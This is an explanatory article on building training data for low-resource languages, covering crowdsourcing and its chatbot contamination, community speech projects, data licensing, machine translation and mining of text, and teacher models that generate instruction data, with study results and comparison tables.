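Researchers can hire large numbers of registered workers for short tasks on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) traces the wide use of such workers partly to a 2008 finding that the pooled labels of non-experts could match those of experts. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), American and British workers earned Prolific's recommended rate of 12 dollars an hour, 1.6 times the US federal minimum wage.

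Cheap labels can become expensive if many of them are unusable. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowd workers to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several, then discarded the answers of 23 of them for inattention or poor quality. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from 40.98 to 93.33 dollars. Local students cost 68.75 dollars per 100 examples and were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowd workers who called themselves experts in English. The student group was small, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The costs still suggest that a project can lose its savings by not vetting its workers.

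*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 Americans short coding tasks from published political science and other research. The crowd workers consistently agreed with the original human labels less often than language models did, and they disagreed with one another most on ambiguous texts. These studies were all in English, a language that many crowd workers speak and researchers can read. A developer hiring Wolof speakers would have fewer people to choose from and more trouble spotting careless work.

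Chatbots have made careless work harder to spot. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowd workers used a language model to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using one to answer open-ended questions. They also surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed chatbot use in their data.

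This figure counts researchers who noticed a problem, so it doesn't measure the share of workers or answers affected. It may well be too low, because 60% of researchers with more than five years' experience had noticed a problem. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

The 44 researchers most often suspected a chatbot because an answer had an AI-like style or came back unusually fast, and 64% mentioned each of these signs. About a third had noticed near-identical answers from different workers. Few used detection software, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell a worker's own answer from one written with a chatbot's help. Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and three-quarters of those had taken precautions such as warnings, attention-check questions, or disabling copy and paste. After finding suspect answers, 57%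 excluded them and 14% kept them unmarked.

The usual signs of chatbot text are less useful in a low-resource language such as Tigrinya, because a developer who doesn't read the language cannot recognise an AI-like style. The project may then pay human prices for machine text, as it may with translators who secretly use machine translation. A worker who checks and corrects a chatbot's draft may still add something, but the project should know that it is paying for corrected machine text.

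Speech projects have a similar problem. In the Mozilla forum thread *Low Quality Russian Script Speech dataset. Synthesized voices*, a user called Libra reported checking 100 to 200 Russian clips in Common Voice and judging 40 to 50% of them to be synthetic. This is one listener's judgement of a small sample. In reply, a member of the Common Voice team said synthetic voices were not welcome and asked volunteers to vote against them. The volunteers earned nothing for those clips, so removing payment would not necessarily solve the problem.

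### Community groups and local partners

In a community organisation, the people who produce the data also decide what to produce. Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers, has made test sets, models and evaluation metrics for African languages. Its 2021 paper on MasakhaNER, a dataset that marks the names of people, places and organisations in African news text, had 61 authors. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) notes that contributors to earlier low-resource projects had complained of too little recognition. SEACrowd, the group behind that paper, therefore made anyone who earned 200 points for submitting or checking images a co-author. Co-authorship rewards a student who wants an academic career, but it is worth much less to a farmer or a shopkeeper, whose way of speaking may be just as important to the dataset.

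TWB Voice belongs to CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that provides language services for aid organisations. Speakers of marginalised languages join the organisation's online community and record their voices for specific projects. CLEAR Global's *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages* is a guide for other groups that want to run such projects, from setup to publishing the dataset.

Karya, a nonprofit in Bengaluru, offers paid work to people who would rarely find a job on Prolific. Workers use a phone app to read sentences aloud, transcribe speech or judge chatbot answers. TIME reports that they earn at least $5 an hour, which is up to 20 times the local minimum wage, according to NDTV. The typical worker is a woman in her early twenties with no formal job.

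By July 2026 Karya had signed up more than 200,000 workers and paid out 4.42 million dollars in wages. That averages at most about 22 dollars a person, or less than five hours' work at the minimum rate. Microsoft, a major client, describes a worker who earned about 25 dollars for some five hours' work spread over 11 days. A few people earn far more, including a Telugu speaker from Andhra Pradesh who has made 2,762 dollars. For most workers, Karya provides a short, well-paid task rather than a job. That would change if it found enough work to meet its target of paying 100 million dollars in wages in India by 2030.

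Part of Karya's work was for Project Vaani, which Google funds to record Indian speech, including dialects. Pollard reports that the project aims to collect more than 150,000 hours from every district in India. India has almost 800 districts, and Karya says in *End of The Year 2025* that it engaged nearly 48,000 contributors in 33 of them between 2023 and May 2025.

African Next Voices relies on partners in each country. It contains 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). *Swivuriso* (2025) describes the South African part, which has 3,000 hours in seven languages. According to NTU Singapore (2025), Maseno Centre for Applied AI collected five languages in Kenya, including Maasai and Somali, Data Science Nigeria collected five more, and RobotsMali recorded Bambara. The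 recordings include read and spontaneous speech on subjects such as farming and health care.

Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports a grant of 2.2 million dollars from the Gates Foundation. If the grant covered the whole project, the cost was 244 dollars per hour of speech and about 122,000 dollars per language. The hourly figure is below the estimated labour cost of transcribing an hour of Bambara, so either the grant paid for faster work in other languages or the project had other funding. The project may have grown since then. Way With Words' *African Speech Data Is Reaching a New Level* cites a count by Lanfrica, a catalogue of African language resources, of more than 18,000 hours in 24 languages and seven countries.

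### Crowdsourcing, crawling and generating images

Cahyawijaya and colleagues compared crowdsourcing with two automatic methods. Their project, SEA-VL, collected pictures of life in Southeast Asia, which are scarce in the datasets used to train models on images and text. Volunteers submitted photographs they had taken, with captions in English and their own language, and obscured faces and number plates. At least two people checked each image, and a third checked it if the first two disagreed too much.

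For the second method, the researchers filtered about 1.28 billion images that others had collected from the web. A program compared each image with reference pictures of Southeast Asia and kept those above a similarity threshold, which the researchers set by having people judge samples of the results. This left about 1.72 million images, or 1.27 million after likely duplicates were removed.

Four image generators also produced pictures of local dishes, landmarks and traditions. People graded each picture from 1 to 3 on whether it showed the right thing and whether it looked natural.

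| | Crowdsourcing | Filtering web images | Generating images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | About 10,000 | About 1.27 million | 50 per category judged |
| Time | 85 days | 4 days | Not reported |
| Culturally relevant | At least 89% | At least 85% | Best model scored 1.42 of 3 for dishes and 1.38 for traditions |
| Caption quality, of 3 | 2.94, written by people | 2.42, written by a model | Not compared |

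(Elsewhere in the paper, Cahyawijaya and colleagues give the number of crowdsourced images as 8,000.)

They recommend filtered web images for large training sets and crowdsourcing for smaller sets that need high quality, such as difficult tests. They advise against generated images for cultural subjects, though this advice may become outdated first because the generators they tried were released in early 2025 or before.

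The four days don't include the human work done earlier. The filter needed reference pictures from two existing collections of images of Southeast Asia, and people had to judge its output before the researchers could choose a threshold. Others had also spent a long time gathering the web images, although a project that reuses them doesn't have to repeat that work. The machine-written captions were in English only, because the models' captions in Southeast Asian languages were too poor to use.

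The volunteers were unevenly spread, as in Aya, with far more photographs coming from Indonesia and Singapore than from Myanmar, Laos or Cambodia. Cahyawijaya and colleagues tried to correct this by giving more points to contributors from countries with fewer participants. They also suggest paying local representatives to travel to rural areas, which would cost much more.

### Who owns the data

Common Voice has traditionally released its recordings under CC0, which places them in the public domain. Anyone can use them for any purpose without asking or paying, and speakers who change their minds cannot withdraw permission from people who already have the data. SiliconANGLE reports that, as generative AI spread, communities began to ask who benefits when large AI companies use the datasets. Some still preferred open data, while others wanted more control or payment.

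Mozilla responded in November 2025 with Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can sell their datasets and decide how others may use them (Mozilla Foundation, *Mozilla Data Collective Redefines How AI Data Is Created*, 2025). Mozilla Common Voice's *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective* promised that Common Voice would also offer a choice of licences, including the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which was drafted with African data in mind. Dholuo, a language of Kenya, now has one dataset in the public domain and another under this licence.

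Most recording work pays only for time. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* argues that a worker may be paid reasonably and still lose out, because the recording's owner goes on making money from it long afterwards. Karya tries to fix this by treating workers as owners. If it resells their data, they receive the proceeds on top of their wages.

Royalties depend on sales, however, and Project Vaani's data is open to everyone. Its contributors earn wages and may benefit from better software in their dialects, but there are no sales to fund royalties. Under a paid or restricted licence, though, a small company in Nairobi might not be able to afford the data, and a large one might leave the language out of its next model because so few of its customers speak it. I think a reasonable compromise is to pay contributors well at the start and publish the data openly,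 unless the community prefers otherwise, since a good wage doesn't depend on later sales.

In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the 60 organisations that signed the September 2026 commitment call for data to be gathered with consent, for non-proprietary data to be open to every developer, and for local ownership so that value returns to the communities that take part. They promise to work on shared open data, honest measurement of progress, usable tools, and safe delivery that protects privacy and communities' control of their data. The signatories include Karya, Masakhane, Mozilla Data Collective and Data Science Nigeria, as well as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Meta, which made NLLB-200, and Cohere, which made Aya, were not among the first 60.

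The text does not specify sums of money, pay rates or languages, and each signatory decides what it will contribute. The Gates Foundation expects the members to work out the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, and that the foundation may nudge partners to fill the larger gaps.

Money may not be the main obstacle to collecting speech. African Next Voices appears to have cost 122,000 dollars a language. At that rate, recording 500 hours of speech in each of 1,000 more languages would cost 122 million dollars, and the Gates Foundation has pledged 1 billion dollars for AI in health, education and farming. But the languages in African Next Voices include Hausa and Yoruba, which have tens of millions of speakers and established local partners. Many of the next 1,000 languages would have neither,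 and organisers would first have to find people willing to record.

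## Translating and aligning text by machine

Even a language with no organisers and few available translators may have a Bible, a news site or some scanned schoolbooks. Software can make training data from such text, or from English text, in three ways. Forward translation turns English into the smaller language. Back-translation turns human-written text in the smaller language into English. Mining searches separate collections in the two languages for sentences that mean the same thing.

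The table shows how each method might handle a saying about patience. *Haba na haba hujaza kibaba* is a Swahili proverb about filling a kibaba, a measure for grain, little by little. The rest of the table is invented for illustration.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward translation | English: "Rome wasn't built in a day." | Machine Swahili: *Roma haikujengwa kwa siku moja.* | A machine wrote the Swahili, and the saying is still about Rome |
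| Back-translation | Swahili: *Haba na haba hujaza kibaba.* | Machine English: "Little and little fills the kibaba." | The English is odd, and the method needs Swahili text and a system that understands it |
| Mining | A collection of Swahili sentences and a collection of English ones | The proverb paired with "Little by little, the bird builds its nest." | The sentences are close in meaning but are not translations, or no match exists |

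Back-translation suits translation systems because the Swahili they learn to write is genuine. Pretraining needs running text more than sentence pairs, and back-translation adds no Swahili that the developer didn't already have. A developer who wants more Swahili has to machine-translate text into it and accept the output.

### Back-translation step by step

Alastruey and colleagues wanted to cover 1,600 languages. For many of these, their only parallel text was the Bible, and for some they had none. They did have web pages and PDFs in about 2,000 languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and took at most 50,000 of each per language.

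The first step splits the documents into sentences. A small model estimates how likely a line break is at each point in the text. A high cut-off gives paragraphs and a lower one gives sentences. Simple rules then divide sentences that are still too long.

Next, a program called GlotLID predicts the language of each sentence and gives a confidence score. Low scores indicated bad text as well as uncertain language, since many low-scoring sentences contained leftover web code or were nonsense. But GlotLID also gives lower scores to good text in small languages, so a single cut-off would have discarded too much of it. The team therefore set a separate cut-off for each language, based on GlotLID's scores for Bible translations, where the language is known.

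Mislabelled documents can fill a dataset with text in the wrong language. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a web collection in almost 200 languages, with samples in 23 of them checked by native or fluent speakers. An estimated 66 to 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. For Asturian the figure was 19 to 31%, often because the text was Spanish. Text in the right language can still come from a narrow range of sources. In up to 25 of the languages, many of them African, Bible websites supplied more than half of the documents.

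The third step is translation. Alastruey and colleagues used NLLB-200 for the 200 languages it covers. For the others, they used a version of Meta's Llama 3 that they had trained on web text and on Bible translations in more than 1,700 languages. For many languages, this model had therefore learned to translate only from the Bible before it was used to translate web pages.

The last step removes bad translations. A model called OmniSONAR turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, whatever their language. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

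similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Simpler checks catch failures that the vectors can miss. A translation with very few distinct characters probably comes from a model stuck in a loop, and one that is identical to its source is just a copy.

The developers still had to choose a minimum similarity score. They measured how similar Bible verses were to their human translations and calculated the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, a measure of how widely the scores spread. They then tried cut-offs of μ − σ, μ and μ + σ, from lenient to strict. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of μ would reject half of the human Bible translations and μ + σ would reject 84%. The method also assumes that OmniSONAR is equally reliable in every language, which Alastruey and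 colleagues themselves call naive.

### How much back-translated data helps

To compare the cut-offs, the team continued training a small Llama model on the same mix of data with and without back-translated pairs. The table gives its chrF++ scores. The groups contain different languages, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Direction and group of languages | No back-translated data | Lenient filter | Middle filter | Strict filter |
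|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English, high-resource | 44.68 | 46.10 | 46.33 | 46.85 |
| From English, mid-resource | 23.97 | 26.11 | 26.60 | 26.19 |
| From English, low-resource | 16.98 | 20.32 | 20.82 | 20.73 |
| From English, very low-resource | 19.97 | 23.60 | 24.34 | 24.08 |
| Into English, very low-resource | 38.21 | 40.93 | 41.29 | 40.98 |

Translation into the very low-resource languages improved most, by 4.4 points under the middle filter, compared with 1.7 for high-resource languages. Its score was still poor, at 24.34. Having the data mattered much more than the choice of filter, since even the lenient filter gave a gain of 3.6 points. The experiment had no unfiltered condition, so filtering may help more than these small differences suggest.

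A second experiment varied the share of back-translated data in each training batch while keeping the size of the batch fixed.

| Share of back-translated data | From English, high-resource | From English, low-resource | From English, very low-resource | Into English, very low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.68 | 16.98 | 19.97 | 38.21 |
| 5% | 46.54 | 18.41 | 21.10 | 39.67 |
| 10% | 46.67 | 18.84 | 21.30 | 40.05 |
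| 20% | 46.93 | 19.25 | 21.13 | 41.11 |
| 50% | 47.41 | 20.13 | 20.72 | 40.82 |
| 75% | 47.73 | 21.16 | 21.16 | 39.88 |

Translation scores for high-resource and low-resource languages kept improving as the synthetic share of the training data rose to 75%. Very low-resource languages did best at 10% or 20%, depending on the direction of translation. The evidence for this peak is weak when translating from English, where the scores at all five shares lie within 0.6 points of each other. It is stronger when translating into English, where 20% beat 75% by 1.2 points. One likely reason for the peak is that a larger synthetic share leaves less room for genuine parallel text, and in these languages the synthetic pairs come from a translation model trained on little besides the Bible.

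The two experiments give different results for very low-resource languages. Both start from the same baseline of 19.97, but the best score is 24.34 in the first and 21.30 in the second, and Alastruey and colleagues don't explain the difference. The gain for these languages is therefore between 1.3 and 4.4 points.

The number of sentences is also uncertain. The table of counts before and after filtering gives about 400 million produced and 230 million kept, but the text gives 270 million and a list of training sources gives 135 million. By the table's count, about 1,300 very low-resource languages share 20 million sentences, an average of about 15,000 each.

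Researchers have often repeated back-translation, using each improved system to translate the same text again and train the next one. Alastruey and colleagues ran only one round and list further rounds among the possible improvements.

### Mining pairs from separate collections

Mining uses the same vectors for a different purpose, to match sentences in other languages with English ones. Alastruey and colleagues used their web sentences in other languages and took the English side from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose it over a second English collection because it was larger and so more likely to contain a match. They split the text and identified its language as before, then turned every sentence into a vector.

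Comparing every sentence with every other is too slow, because a million sentences on one side and a billion on the other make a quadrillion possible pairs. The team therefore compressed the vectors and used a search program that quickly finds each sentence's three nearest neighbours.

This produced only about 100,000 sentences in some 60 languages. Adding them to the training data moved the average score for very low-resource languages from 18.32 to 18.52 when translating from English, and from 37.71 to 37.67 when translating into English. Some languages gained more, such as Greek (47.4 to 48.8), Turkish (43.7 to 44.9) and NKo (13.00 to 13.67). Since each result comes from a single comparison, the gain of 0.67 for NKo could easily be due to chance.

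Mining can work much better where people have already translated a lot. Oepen and colleagues found 1.1 billion sentence pairs between English and 28 European languages. They matched documents first, rather than comparing sentences across the whole collection. Their software translated each foreign document into rough English to find its English match, then aligned, cleaned and deduplicated the sentences. Danish yielded more than 120 million pairs, but Nynorsk, the less common of Norway's two written standards, yielded only about 350,000. Websites publish the same page in English and Danish much more often than in English and Nynorsk.

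Better search methods cannot find translations that nobody has written. For languages with few bilingual websites, Alastruey and colleagues suggest looking for translation pairs with related languages instead of English. Their example is Spanish and Portuguese, but the same idea would apply to a small language and its larger neighbour.

### Forward translation on the scale of pretraining

Fifteen thousand sentences can improve a translation system, but pretraining a language model takes billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). In a language with little text online, forward translation is the only one of the three methods that can supply that much text.

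Oepen and colleagues translated English web pages into 36 mostly European languages with OPUS-MT, a family of small, fast translation models. These models handle only short passages, so the software split each document into sentences, joined short sentences into segments of about 1,000 characters to give the model some context, and reassembled the document after translation. Translating FineWeb-Edu produced about 1 trillion tokens, and translating Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's filtered collection of English web pages, produced another 2.3 trillion.

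*MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Nemotron-CC translations have since grown to about 4.8 trillion tokens in the same number of languages, all from one sample of 155 million English documents. The collection has 178 billion tokens of Maltese, compared with 1 billion in the web text of HPLT 3.0, but for German the web text is over five times larger than the translations.

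For some languages, MultiSynt/MT also contains translations by Tower+, a family of larger language models specialised in translation. Idahl and colleagues chose their translation systems partly through a small blind test, in which one native speaker of each of seven languages rated six systems' translations of ten documents. Tower+ came first in every language, and OPUS-MT scored about as well on average as the general-purpose language models. They set no minimum quality score for individual documents, so the collection includes some bad translations.

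They then trained small language models, each on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or HPLT 2.0, an earlier collection of ordinary web text. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the model trained on translations matched the final score of the model trained on web text after only about 28 billion tokens. After the full 100 billion, it scored about 15% higher.

Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that better source documents, rather than translation, could explain the whole gain from machine-translated text. The English documents were the ones that NVIDIA's quality classifier had rated highest, while the web text in the other languages had been through a different and weaker selection. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because few languages have 100 billion tokens of native text that would pass such a strict filter. A bigger gap in the evidence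 is that none of the five languages is short of text. Idahl and colleagues have not verified the benefit for languages like Maltese and Irish, which gained the most data.

### A pipeline with a quality threshold

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, an Indian research group, made 2.83 trillion tokens in India's 22 officially listed languages. They checked each translation before keeping it.

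For the twelve larger languages, Google's open model Gemma 4 translated each English document whole. The same model then compared each translation with the original, scored it from 0 to 100, and listed the errors it found. The pipeline kept translations that scored at least 75. It sent the others back to the model with the list of errors, and kept the rewritten version only if it scored at least 75.

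Rewriting supplied 5% of the Hindi tokens in the final collection and 36% of the Kannada ones. Without it, the collection would have been much smaller in the languages that were hard for the translator. But the scores may be too high, because the model judged its own work. When the researchers planted errors in translations, the model was worst at detecting missing passages and leftover English words. People reviewed only samples, starting with 92 Hindi documents.

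For the ten smaller languages, a specialised Indian model did the translation, Gemma scored the output against a different cut-off for each language, and no translations were rewritten. The researchers have not yet established whether Gemma's scores agree with native speakers' judgements in these languages. A score of 75 in Hindi may therefore indicate a quite different quality of translation from a passing score in Bodo or Santali.

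Manipuri has its own script, Meitei Mayek, but the translator was unstable when writing long texts in that script. The pipeline therefore had it write Manipuri in Bengali script, then replaced the characters using a fixed table. Several Bengali characters correspond to the same Meitei Mayek character, so some distinctions disappear, and native readers still have to check the result.

Many Indians also type their languages in Latin letters, so the pipeline converted part of its output to that script. Training on native-script text did little to improve performance on such text. On a school mathematics test in Malayalam written in Latin letters, a model trained on native-script translations scored 30.1, while one trained on the converted text scored 73.1. The two training mixes differed in other ways, but probably not enough to explain the 43-point gap.

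The researchers also compared translated and natural text directly by training a model on 45 billion tokens of Indian-language text from different sources. They tested it on MILU, a set of questions from Indian exams.

| Indian-language text in the training mix | MILU score |
|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 47.1 |
| Older translations of English Wikimedia pages | 60.8 |
| Natural web text and PDFs, in three different mixes | 61.7 to 62.1 |
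| Natural text and translations together | 63.3 |

Translations alone gave more than 90% of the improvement that natural text gave, and using both worked best. Adding NVIDIA's new translations to natural text raised the score 1.3 points above a baseline made from the public collections. The gain was 8 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test translated from English.

More translated text brought diminishing returns. For a model trained on Punjabi, a pool of 10 billion translated tokens raised the mathematics score from 66.7 to 78.2, but tripling the pool added only another 1.6 points. Each result comes from one training run, so differences of a point or so are not reliable.

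NVIDIA then used some of the data in a commercial-scale model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a round of training on 100 billion tokens, 10 billion of them Indian-language text, both natural and translated. Scores on five Indian-language tests rose by 5.0 to 9.8 points. The chrF++ score for translating from English into twelve Indian languages rose from 35.43 to 47.47. These large gains can't be credited to the translated text alone, because NVIDIA didn't test it separately on this model.

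### Translationese and the tests that miss it

The main objection to translated data is translationese. A model trained on translated text may write stiff Irish and know more about American high schools than about Irish ones. Many multilingual tests would not detect this because they are also translated from English. A model can do well on an American history question translated into Irish without knowing what Irish speakers would ask about or how they would phrase it.

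Idahl and colleagues found signs of this problem in their own results. They trained three Swedish models, each on the output of a different translator, and human raters had clearly ranked the translators. All three models scored almost the same on the standard tests, which are mostly multiple choice and so show little about how well a model writes.

They therefore had the models continue sentences in five languages and asked another language model to judge the fluency of the continuations. This time the ranking of the models matched the ranking of the translators. All three models trained on translations also did at least as well as one trained on native text, which suggests that translationese did little harm. But when people compared pairs of continuations without knowing their origin, the model trained on native text won more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish. The model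 trained on translations won more often only in Bokmål, the more common Norwegian standard. Idahl and colleagues call this result preliminary because it rests on 482 judgements, only 20 of them for Spanish. Still, speakers' preferences about fluency deserve more weight than a language model's judgements.

The researchers also searched the translated and native collections together for the 20 training documents most similar to each test question. If the two collections covered the tested topics equally well, each would supply about half of these documents. Translations supplied 53% for one common test and 82% for another, a set of school science questions. Models trained on translated text may therefore score higher partly because that text covers more of the tested topics.

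The clearest comparison is in Norwegian, which has a large set of tests that people created for the language. Idahl and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their Norwegian data, two on native web text and two on translations. Both native-data models were better at completing Norwegian idioms throughout training, and they also did better on quiz questions from NRK, the public broadcaster. The results were the same in Bokmål and Nynorsk, and the native-data models scored higher on average across all 33 tasks. Later in training, the models trained on translations did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests of common sense and elementary science.

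Idahl and colleagues conclude that translated data should complement native data, not replace it, and the Indian results support this. A Norwegian developer can be selective because more than 50 billion tokens of native Bokmål are available. An Irish developer has about 1 billion native tokens, which is too few to pretrain a model on alone, so in practice they have to add translated data.

Translation can also damage tests. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* used leading language models to translate a science test and a programming test with a generic instruction. Some questions lost words like "except" or "not", which reverses the correct answer. In others, two opposite answers became nearly the same. In the programming test, a loose translation of "substring" or "subsequence" could describe a different program from the one the checking software expected.

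Native tests also need checking. MILU included questions that referred to missing charts or passages, and removing or repairing the faulty ones raised three models' scores by 1.4 to 1.6 points. That is slightly more than NVIDIA's new translations had added to a model's score on the same test.

### Native and translated instruction data

The effect of translation is easier to test with instruction data, because people can write enough of it for a fair comparison. In *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned eight models on Spanish, Russian and Chinese examples from the Aya Dataset that speakers had written. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of Aya examples machine-translated from English.

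Models trained on native examples usually did better than models trained on translated ones on Russian questions written by native speakers and on two Chinese exams. They also did better on a translated reading test in which the model had to write the answer. There was no clear difference on translated mathematics problems or a translated multiple-choice exam. For open-ended questions, the result depended on which automatic judge was used and whether the questions were native or translated. The gap on tests that required writing was larger for stronger models, probably because weak models get so much wrong that small differences don't show.

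Native examples might be better than translated ones because they contain local knowledge or because they contain no translation errors. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues translated the native Russian and Chinese examples into English and back, which kept the original content but added two rounds of machine translation errors. Models trained on these examples did better than models trained on examples translated once from English, so missing local knowledge seems to do more harm than translation errors.

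This may not hold for low-resource languages. Machine translation into Spanish, Russian and Chinese was already good in 2024, so there were few translation errors to cause harm. The Russian set also had only 423 examples. In Wolof or Tigrinya, bad translation could easily matter more than missing local content.

Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *EuroAlpaca*, studied a kind of error that even a fluent translation can introduce. Suppose an English example has a request for a word that rhymes with "cat" and the answer "hat". In a correct Spanish translation, the request is for a word that rhymes with *gato*, but the answer is *sombrero*, which doesn't rhyme. Or the request may be to correct a grammatical mistake in a sentence, and the translator silently fixes the mistake, leaving nothing to correct. The Spanish is good in both cases, but training on such examples teaches the model to ignore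 the request.

Researchers used a language model to sort 51,760 English examples by how they should be adapted for other languages. The model classified 54% as suitable for translating whole and another 25% as having parts that had to stay unchanged, such as computer code or a fixed set of labels. The remaining 21% needed to be replaced with new examples that served the same purpose, such as a Spanish rhyme in place of an English one. The model wrote these new examples and checked the finished set in 50 European languages.

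Sant and colleagues then fine-tuned four small models in each language on plain translations and on the adapted examples. One test measured how closely the models' answers resembled reference answers, and another checked whether the models followed instructions that software can verify, such as a required number of words. Plain translations improved resemblance but cut accuracy on the instructions by 29.8% compared with the same models before fine-tuning. The adapted examples raised that accuracy by 12.9% and gave the best resemblance scores.

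The experiment shows that training on plain translations can leave a model worse than if it had received no extra training, and that much of this damage can be avoided without hiring writers in 50 languages. It included no native examples, so it doesn't show how close careful adaptation comes to them.

In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, instruction data raised models' ratings by nearly 100 points when people compared their answers, but brought only marginal gains on standard tests. English instructions tended to work better than Basque ones, so even developers with good native data may want to include some English.

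Developers with very little native data have supplemented it with translations. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compared several translation systems, chose Google Translate, and had two native speakers rate 50 of its sentences for meaning and for the quality of the Wolof. The paper mixed the translated instructions with native and bilingual sources, and considers the translations imperfect but reliable enough to learn from. A sample of 50 sentences is enough to reject a bad translation system, but too small to find most of the broken tasks that Sant and colleagues describe. Developers can also improve the prompts after translating them, which gave better results than translation alone in *The Art of Asking* (2025).

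## Prompts, answers and labels written by models

A translation program needs an existing text to translate, but a general-purpose language model can also write a new request in Tagalog, answer one, or label whether a message is angry or dangerous. Developers can use such a model as a teacher, fine-tuning a smaller student model on the examples it generates.

### Three ways to use a teacher

In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) distinguish three methods, which they call translate, respond and generate. Suppose a developer wants Tagalog instruction data about floods. These examples are invented, and Tagalog text is shown in English.

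| Method | What the teacher starts from | Request in the new pair | Answer in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | An English request: "My basement flooded. How do I dry it out?" | My basement has flooded. How will I dry it? | Rent a dehumidifier and call your insurance company. |
| Respond | A request that a Tagalog speaker once typed into a chatbot | The flood got into the house again. Can we still eat the rice? | No. Throw away any rice that the floodwater touched. |
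| Generate | A few Tagalog pairs on other subjects, as models to imitate | What are the important steps in preparing for a flood? | Here are five important steps to keep your family safe. |

In all three methods the teacher model writes the answer, whereas a developer who translates a whole English question-answer pair also keeps the English answer. The methods differ in whether the question comes from an English speaker, a speaker of the target language or the teacher itself. Having the teacher respond to speakers' own requests stays closest to real use, but few languages have many such requests already written. Having it generate the questions takes only a handful of examples, but will probably produce questions that anybody would think of.

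### Which models make good teachers

Developers often pick the largest teacher they can get. Miranda and colleagues tested this practice with ten teachers of up to 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Each teacher wrote three sets of 10,500 pairs in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish, using each method for a third of each set. The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on each set.

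They scored each teacher on its data and on its students. The data score combines the variety of the requests, the variety of the answers, how predictable the answers are to the untrained student (a rough sign of fluency), and a grade from 1 to 5 given by another model. The student score comes from tests of cultural knowledge, chat and mathematics:

gap recovered = (student − base) ÷ (reference − base)

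The base is OLMo 3 before fine-tuning, and the reference is the version its developers fine-tuned. If the base scores 40 on a test, the reference 50 and the student 48, the student has recovered 0.8 of the gap. The researchers added the two scores and rescaled the sum so that an average teacher gets 0.

| Teacher | Billions of parameters | Average of six languages | German | Indonesian | Arabic |
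|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 0.73 | 1.66 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32 | 0.71 | 1.47 | 1.15 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 0.60 | 1.76 | 0.15 | −0.46 |
| Command A | 104 | 0.55 | 1.67 | 1.06 | −1.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 0.47 | 1.64 | −0.11 | −0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Undisclosed | 0.46 | 1.77 | 1.00 | −1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 0.18 | −0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | −0.36 | 0.89 | 0.32 | −1.69 |

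(Two small IBM models, which scored about 0.3, are left out.)

Llama 3.1 70B did worse than a Gemma model a seventeenth of its size, and Miranda and colleagues conclude that size doesn't significantly predict how well a model teaches. This holds for models from different companies, but within the Gemma and Llama families the larger model had the higher average every time, so a developer who has settled on a family should still try its larger versions. The ranking is probably out of date, since Google has replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4.

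The Arabic results are somewhat suspect. Command A's Arabic data got the best grades of any teacher, 4.0 out of 5, yet its students had the lowest scores. The data from IBM's Granite 4.0 got 2.5, and its students scored highest by a wide margin. The formula may be the reason, because it divides by the gap between the reference and the base, which would magnify noise if that gap is small in Arabic. Across all languages, the data score and the student score had only a moderate rank correlation of 0.41.

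The best method also depended on the teacher. Generating worked best for German with Gemma 3 27B and Aya Expanse. In Arabic, responding was the best method for Gemma (0.80) and the worst for Aya Expanse (−1.35). The recommendation to translate or respond in less-resourced languages therefore has little evidence behind it, although it makes sense that a teacher with poor examples to imitate would generate poor data. The evidence is firmer that the choice of translator matters. The average score was 1.36 when Gemma translated the requests and answered them itself, compared with 0.80 when a small version of NLLB-200 translated them and Gemma wrote the answers.

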